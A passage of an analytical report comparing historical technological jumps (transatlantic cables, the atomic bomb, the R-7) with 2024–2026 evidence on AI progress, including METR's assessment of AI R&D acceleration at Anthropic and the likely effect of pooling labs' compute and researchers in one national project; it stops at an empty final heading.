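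Aircraft themselves had made no such leap. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, so the first crossing added sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed to the transatlantic record all at once.

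In 1957 the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, caused a similar jump, of about 500 years of progress, in the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Because such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, it must travel at about 7,000 knots to get across at all. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series managed 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump.

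The size of a jump can depend heavily on what is measured, as the telegraph shows. In 1858 a message from New York to London took more than a week by ship. The first transatlantic cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, which for a short message was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But for anything longer than about 1,400 words, a ship was still faster. The cable failed within weeks, and Cyrus Field, the businessman behind it, needed another eight years to raise the money and lay one that lasted. The new cable was a further jump of 1,335 years.

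### Who made the ten jumps

AI Impacts did not set out to test whether concentrating work in one project leads to jumps. It grouped its trends by what they measured, and did not record how many organisations were competing in a field or how money and talent were spread among them. The classification in the last column of the table is therefore this report's own, based mainly on Grace's descriptions of the ten events.

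| Event | Jump in years | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | State project |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | About 400 | Private venture |
| First transatlantic cable, 1858 | 2,085 | Private venture |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | 1,335 | Private venture |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | State project |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Rival teams |
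| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | State project |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 7,000 | State project |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | About 500 | State project |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 140 | Rival teams |

State projects made five of the jumps, private ventures three and rival teams two. No lone inventor made any of them. Field and Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer behind the *Great Eastern*, came closest, but both needed companies to pay for the work.

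Several of these labels are debatable. The R-7 was a single project inside the Soviet Union, but the United States launched its own intercontinental missile in the same year, so it could equally count as the work of rivals. The first cable company was private, but according to The Durango Herald, the British and American governments backed it. The George Washington Bridge came from a single public project, but every bridge has one builder. The project did not employ most of the world's bridge engineers, so it wasn't centralised development in the sense that matters for AI.

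Ten cases could show very little even if every label were correct. If they were a random sample of all large jumps, finding five state projects among the ten would be compatible with a true share of between about 19 and 81 per cent. They are not a random sample, and nobody has counted the state projects that produced no jump. If governments ran half of all ambitious engineering projects, they would have made half of the jumps even if their projects were no more likely than others to produce one. The table does rule out the claim that only centralised state projects make large jumps.

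### Jumps that somebody chose to pay for

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand for that. It lost money for years before its owners sold it, and its buyers used it to lay the second transatlantic cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. (Its jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years if one expects ship size to follow the accelerating curve that fits the Royal Navy's warships.)

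Germany's Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, fired its shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. Its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

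Christiano's argument that competition for profit prevents large leaps doesn't cover cases like these, because expected earnings didn't hold the builders back. A government may be especially free to ignore the cost, though Brunel's investors in effect did the same. But both jumps were in a single feature, size or height, that was only loosely related to usefulness. Single features also jumped more often in AI Impacts' data, where the 16 trends that measured one feature of a product averaged 4.6 jumps each and the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the three trends meant to measure overall value for money had any jumps.

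### Why the atomic bomb was a jump

The Manhattan Project has become a common model for AI policy. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024, and that the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Whether the Manhattan Project is evidence for such plans depends on what caused the technological jump it made.

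Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, chemical explosives went from roughly half to roughly twice the power of TNT by weight. "Fat Man", the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 if one fits other plausible trends to the earlier data.

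The jump in explosive power from chemical to nuclear bombs was mostly due to physics. Grace (2015) compared the energy stored in various materials, and the weakest nuclear source on the list holds about 4,000 times as much per kilogram as the richest chemical fuel. Because nothing lies between them, even a poor nuclear bomb was likely to be far more powerful than the best chemical one.

A large potential doesn't always produce a jump, however. The first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined ones were only slightly faster, although jets could eventually go much faster. Grace thinks nuclear weapons could not have started out weak, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A reader objected that weak nuclear devices are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the force of only ten tons of TNT. But it was very light, and for its weight it was still far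 more powerful than any chemical explosive. AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the gap in energy and only indirectly to the chain reaction.

This threshold differs from the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's pile. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that his comparison has nothing to do with the record for explosives. An AI system could in principle cross a threshold like the pile's while the world's best systems continued to improve on trend.

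### What concentration and secrecy contributed

The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and much of this paid for speed. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* reports that when the project's leaders had to choose between several approaches, they commonly pursued all of them at once. Roughly half the money went on enriching uranium, by several methods in parallel. Other countries later built bombs, or came close, for far less.

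Concentration therefore produced the bomb sooner, but it probably had little effect on the size of the jump. If a smaller programme had taken until 1955 to build the same weapon, the jump would have been ten years smaller, out of about 7,000, by AI Impacts' calculation. Grace argues that even if people had spent a tiny amount on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would still have gone straight from having none to having powerful ones.

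The threshold may have encouraged the concentration. If no weak version of a weapon is worth building, a government must either spend heavily or stay out. A single huge project and a jump would then appear together even though the project didn't cause the jump. Grace calls this explanation speculative, and the war is an obvious alternative explanation, since it made the United States willing to spend almost any amount to finish sooner.

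Secrecy explains even less of the jump, though it made the bomb a greater surprise to the public. The scientists on the project followed the work from month to month, and they too had nothing stronger than chemical explosives until the first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union made the same jump in explosive power in 1949, which shows that a second builder could achieve it, although the Soviet effort wasn't independent because its spies had obtained the American design.

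The Manhattan Project helped determine who had the bomb first and when. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years earlier even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible. Few organisations other than a government at war would have spent so much so soon after physicists changed their minds.

The jump was also much smaller when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for TNT itself. Including the whole project's cost raises the figure for the bombs to about $111,000. The cost advantage came with mass production. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as conventional firebombing for the same number of deaths.

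### State money without a jump

Governments also pay for the largest particle accelerators, which only a few laboratories, such as CERN, can build. AI Impacts checked three measures of their performance and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Physicists can learn something from a machine slightly more powerful than the last, so they have reason to build the intermediate sizes, whereas there was no useful intermediate size between TNT and an atomic bomb.

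This comparison supports the view that the bomb's jump came from physics, but the two cases differ in other ways. Accelerator laboratories publish their work, and no government has increased spending on them as abruptly as the United States did on the bomb.

Wartime radar is better evidence that a surge of state money can speed up progress. Sempere counts it as a jump because massive government funding of parallel efforts produced one improved version after another within a few years. There was no single leap between versions, so radar is closer to very fast progress than to the bomb's jump. Because the funding was spread across several efforts, radar supports spending more on research, but not necessarily putting all the money into one project.

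## Is AI progress now steady, accelerating or jumping?

AI progress has accelerated since 2024 on most of the measures that go back far enough to show a trend. Some also show a step, but these steps are equal to months of progress at the earlier rate, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. The timing of the acceleration varies by measure. Benchmark scores began to climb faster in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026.

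### Benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used, covers models back to 2021. According to Epoch AI, the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. It rose by about 8 points a year between December 2021, when Google's GLaM scored 109, and April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo scored 127. It then rose by about 17 points a year, reaching 154 with Gemini 3 Pro by November 2025.

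The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The index would show a step if reasoning models only started from a higher level, and a bend if developers also improved them faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested both possibilities by fitting eight curves to the data up to a given date and checking how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's population curve did.

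They repeated the exercise on four measures. On three of them (the index, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of task length, and a set of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so under this model progress both jumped and accelerated. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so progress may have accelerated without jumping.

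On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line described progress best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller where success is harder to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the researchers could easily have missed a break in the trend.

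### Task length

METR's time horizon for a model is how long humans take to do the programming tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main results, which let us calculate how quickly the horizon has been doubling.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
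| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The doubling time seems to keep shrinking, but the last figure is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest test tasks and failed too few for METR to set a precise upper limit. A horizon of 5 hours would mean a doubling time of about eight months since GPT-5, longer than before, while 66 hours would mean six weeks. So the measurement is compatible with either a slowdown or a leap. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that improvement was still fast and still getting harder to measure.

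Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, recent AI agents wrote fixes for real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. This exaggeration need not distort the trend, because if benchmarks always overstate ability by the same proportion, the measured rate of improvement is still correct.

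Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the stronger claim that the trend is wrong too. Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to measure the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This directly challenges the view that progress is accelerating, though the data covers four months at one company.

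### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest break is in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss measures a model's error in predicting each token (a word or part of a word) of OpenAI's own code, which the models have not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models have scored below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

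*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Joined lines can show a change in slope but not a sudden drop, so we can't tell from this fit whether the loss fell all at once or over several models.

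OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to using AI to automate AI development. It adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), adds detail to that account in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as bringing together two years of research. Solving its pretraining problems also let the company use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. On this reading, an overhang of both ideas and compute caused the break, though gw offers this only as the default explanation unless a better one is found.

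OpenAI's own figures lend it some support. The loss fell by 0.08 in the year or so between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At that rate, it would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026. OpenAI was still anticipating a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, so even after the acceleration it was behind the trend set by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under AI Impacts' formula, catching up to an old trend isn't a jump. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and loss shouldn't be expected to fall in a straight line forever, because some of the text is impossible to predict.

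Progress continued during the flat stretch before 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. OpenAI's gains in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training done after pretraining, and the loss doesn't measure the effects of that later training. The post also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for that.

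Benchmarks don't show the 2026 break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. The loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model reason at length. A model could therefore be much better at single predictions but gain less than expected from long reasoning. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

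### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has also looked for an acceleration from inside a company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the hours of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records. According to the extracts published by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these covered test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, gains from better algorithms and spending on AI agents. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

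The main calculation compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

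That result depends on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. With the internal models included, a single jump can't explain all of the change. Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. So the chart is good evidence that the slope increased, but it can't show whether there was also a jump.

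Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledges. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its present pace look faster.

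METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested earlier in the year that Mythos's scores might be due to an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that they don't explain why it has lasted.

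METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. The 80 per cent estimate is less well supported than the doubling, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

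Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this same point, where AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company said it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, went further after reading the public version, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold.

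### How much of the research AI does

The steepest rise in automation is in the share of Anthropic's work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which went from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. This share can rise quickly even if AI improves gradually, because people decide how much to delegate and may hand over much more once they start to trust the system. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI still accelerates research mainly by assisting people, rather than by completing work with so little supervision.

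Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers merged per person was constant from 2021 to 2024. This amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

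In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and research output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The power for code is then one half, so multiplying the code by 8 multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that output more than doubled under every standard model he tried. The calculation assumes that each line is as good as before. If eight times as much code were worth only twice as much, the same formula would give a gain of about 40 per cent.

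Employees give much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double the average for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

### Mathematics in 2026

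Mathematics is the field where people most often describe a sudden change. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, major results came so quickly that staff saw one long-standing question after another solved in a single Slack thread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI called the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics.

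Test scores rose abruptly too. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had predicted that the best score would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, he reported that it had reached 94 per cent by September.

A percentage score can surge even if ability rises in a straight line. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty:

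chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and all questions are equally hard, a model that starts 4 points below their difficulty and gains 2 points a year will score 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent in successive years. Its ability grows at a constant rate, but its score rises by 10 percentage points in the first year and 38 in each of the next two.

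Open problems also exaggerate the effect, because a model either proves a theorem or doesn't, and mathematicians have built up a large stock of unsolved problems. When a new model becomes able to prove theorems of a certain difficulty, it can work through every unsolved problem at that level within weeks. Similarly, aircraft speed had improved for sixteen years before the first transatlantic flight, so the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped in a single day. Part of the rush of results in 2026 therefore came from a backlog, and famous results could become less frequent once models have solved the problems within their reach.

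It is harder to tell whether the underlying ability rose smoothly. In Epoch AI's April 2026 test, mathematics followed the same pattern as the overall index: it jumped when reasoning models arrived and improved faster from then on. The acceleration therefore began well before the famous proofs. But the test ended before the most important results, so it can't show whether mathematical ability jumped again later in the year. The loss can't show this either, because reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.

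OpenAI also stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Even if the loss had fallen perfectly smoothly, a forecaster would not have known that models would start solving famous problems at a loss of 0.76.

### What each side can claim

We can compare the breaks on different measures using AI Impacts' formula. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is based on where Anthropic itself placed the model, above a line through the company's earlier leading models.

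| Change | Earlier pace | Gain | Time taken | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on the Epoch index, December 2024 | 7.9 points a year | 5.9 points | 3 months | 6 months |
| Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index, 2026 | 13.6 points a year | 5.8 points above the line | Already subtracted | 5 months |
| All Anthropic's progress, October 2025 to October 2026 | 1 year's progress a year | 1.9 years' progress | 1 year | 11 months |
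| OpenAI's loss, nine months from February 2026 | 0.022 a year | 0.117 | 9 months | 4.6 years |

Someone who believes progress is smooth can point out that only two of the changes here, o1 and Mythos, came from a single model, and each was worth about half a year of progress. The other two built up over several models. OpenAI's loss is the only large number in the table, and OpenAI attributes it to years of research and investment, with little help from self-improvement. General benchmarks showed no matching break.

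The same evidence also gives considerable support to the view that AI progress jumps. Epoch AI's best-fitting description includes a step, and Anthropic's chart can plausibly be read as showing one too. OpenAI's loss may have fallen seven times as fast because of an accumulated stock of ideas and compute, the kind of overhang that people who expect jumps have long warned about. AI's record in mathematics supports Yudkowsky's point that gradual improvement in a technology can have abrupt effects, because slightly weaker AIs had not been proving slightly less famous hypotheses each year since 2023.

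The evidence best fits a fast but smooth takeoff. Progress has sped up at least once, AI now seems to be part of the reason, and no leading model has jumped years ahead of the previous one on a broad measure of ability. This evidence doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue, which depends on r. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and said it was not confident in the conclusion.

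### What forecasters make of it

Forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates during 2026. In February, Kwa published a simple model, listed among METR's notes, in which AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi also says that the doubling METR found is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid takeoff.

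Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's internal research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" from Anthropic's figures gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both calculations assume that the recent trend will hold, but a few months of data or a handful of models is weak evidence that it will. Naam thinks progress is already falling behind such forecasts. In the OpenAI data, the length of task that models can reliably finish grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* implied, and the gap is widening.

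Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

OpenAI makes the same comparison and thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. It concedes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, a model that finds them all at once could cause a larger step than any in the table. But new training methods, unlike proofs, need training runs to confirm them, so the advances would probably take longer to arrive.

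Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

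## Would pooling computers and researchers in one project cause a jump?

AI progress has accelerated since 2024, while several companies have competed to build the best systems. Merging their projects would suddenly increase the leading project's computing power by about as much as it now grows in a year. The effect on the speed of research afterwards is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much the companies duplicate one another's work and how efficiently one large organisation would use the combined resources.

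### How much compute would one project gain?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and 500 times that used for the largest model when they wrote.

One estimate assumes that the US government would gather most private AI chips into one project and spend the same share of the economy on it as the Apollo programme took at its peak, about $244 billion a year. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A projection based on Nvidia's sales gave 3 × 10²⁹. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but the government could give the project priority access to power from gas-fired plants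 already planned for 2027.

Compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 500-fold increase would take four and a half years. The project would take two and a half, so the jump is two years by AI Impacts' formula. Merging accounts for about half of that, since Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing resources, with no extra construction, would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, or about a year's growth.

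The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and leaves out any rise in chip prices caused by the project's own demand. A war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of chips. Developers also scale up training runs in stages, with test runs along the way, which takes time however many chips a project has.

The spending assumption is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3 per cent of American GDP. Spending on Apollo peaked at 0.8 per cent. A national project would now contribute mainly by pooling chips that companies are buying anyway.

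Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer figures on how those chips are divided. It estimates how much compute each of five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. The last column divides the combined total by each laboratory's figure.

| Laboratory | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Gain if all five merged |
|---|---|---|
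| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 3.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 3.9 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 5.1 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6.2 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10 times |

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a 3.5-fold gain equals about 11 months of growth. If compute accounts for half of AI progress and better software for the other half, as Forethought assumed in its simulation, the merger would bring overall progress forward by five to six months, a jump about as large as the one caused by the release of o1.

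The merged project could get more compute by taking chips from other uses. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its users. If all five laboratories stopped serving customers, together they would have seven times OpenAI's research compute, but they would lose the revenue that pays for it. A government could also requisition chips from the cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. That is roughly five to eight times what OpenAI was using, depending on how many of the chips were already running. However, much of that compute runs other companies' services.

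The gain could be smaller if the pooled computers are far apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a method of training one model at several sites that rarely exchange data. Using eight sites instead of one lowers performance as much as losing a third of the compute, which would reduce OpenAI's 3.5-fold gain to 2.3-fold. Dedicated fibre links between data centres should avoid much of this loss.

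The gain also depends on how unequal the laboratories are when they merge. Merging five equal laboratories would give the project five times the compute of any one of them. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, so Anthropic is catching up. But the market may concentrate compute before any government does. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their compute a third faster than the rest of the world, they could hold about 80 per cent of the world's compute within five years. If the two were equal by then, merging them would only double the leader's compute.

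### Would the researchers achieve more together?

Suppose five equal laboratories merge, and λ, which measures the benefit of having more researchers work at the same time, is 0.5. The merged team has five times the researchers and makes √5, or about 2.2, times as much progress as one laboratory did.

Whether AI as a whole speeds up by that much depends on how much the five laboratories shared before merging. If they kept every result secret and made the same discoveries separately, the best of them advanced only as fast as a single laboratory, and merging brings the full 2.2-fold gain. If they shared every result immediately, they were already working as one team, so there is nothing to gain from merging. Real laboratories are somewhere between these two cases.

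It is hard to tell how much a merger of AI companies would speed up progress. OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved their Olympiad results at nearly the same time, which may mean that ideas already spread quickly between companies and a merger would add little. But the two companies may instead have duplicated each other's work, in which case merging would help a lot.

The value of λ is uncertain too. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined estimates from many studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. With λ at 0.2, five merged laboratories would be only 1.4 times as productive as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, which gives a factor of 3.3. It also suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first. In that case λ would fall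 as the population grew, so merging very large laboratories would gain less than merging small ones.

Some small experiments with AI agents resemble the choice between separate and merged laboratories. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working separately did better than one on three of four tasks, scoring 21 per cent higher on one of them, but gained nothing on a task in AI-training research. Agents that could communicate scored 13 per cent higher than separate agents on one problem and slightly lower on another. Whether or not the agents communicated, progress levelled off as their working sessions grew longer.

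*AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising agents that write fast code for AI chips. Agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles produced code that took 2 to 28 per cent less time to run than code from agents working independently, and 1 to 34 per cent less than code from agents that shared findings but had no specialised roles. The second range has a higher maximum, so in at least one case sharing without roles must have produced slower code than working independently. One possible reason is that agents who see the same results settle on the same approach too early.

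These tasks are tiny compared with a laboratory's work, but they suggest that the benefit of pooling depends on how a project divides the work. They also show no sudden gain at a particular team size. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula to the performance of AI research agents as their number and working time increased, and found smooth, predictable gains. The formula has diminishing returns built in, so its close fit is stronger evidence that the gains are smooth than that they diminish at the exact rate it describes.

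### The limits of parallel research

Under the standard growth equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

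AI research has similar limits. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't speed up the sequence of steps within each run. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology". At any moment, these tools allow only a certain number of researchers to work together usefully, and adding more contributes nothing.

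Suppose a laboratory runs a million AI researchers and has tools that can coordinate two million. A merger gives it a total of five million, but the three million it can't coordinate add nothing. With λ at 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.2. If the laboratory had already reached its coordination limit, the merger would add nothing until somebody improved the tools. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's compute could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, so automated laboratories might reach such a limit without merging.

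The long-run outcome depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with growth in the number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, Trammell finds that an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

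AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's experiment logs. Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. A single laboratory would also benefit from this, so it isn't a reason to merge. Better AI may even weaken the case for merging human staff. In the theoretical model of *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the best size for a human team falls as AI agents improve, because each person produces more work for the others to keep up with.

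### What pooling does to the feedback loop

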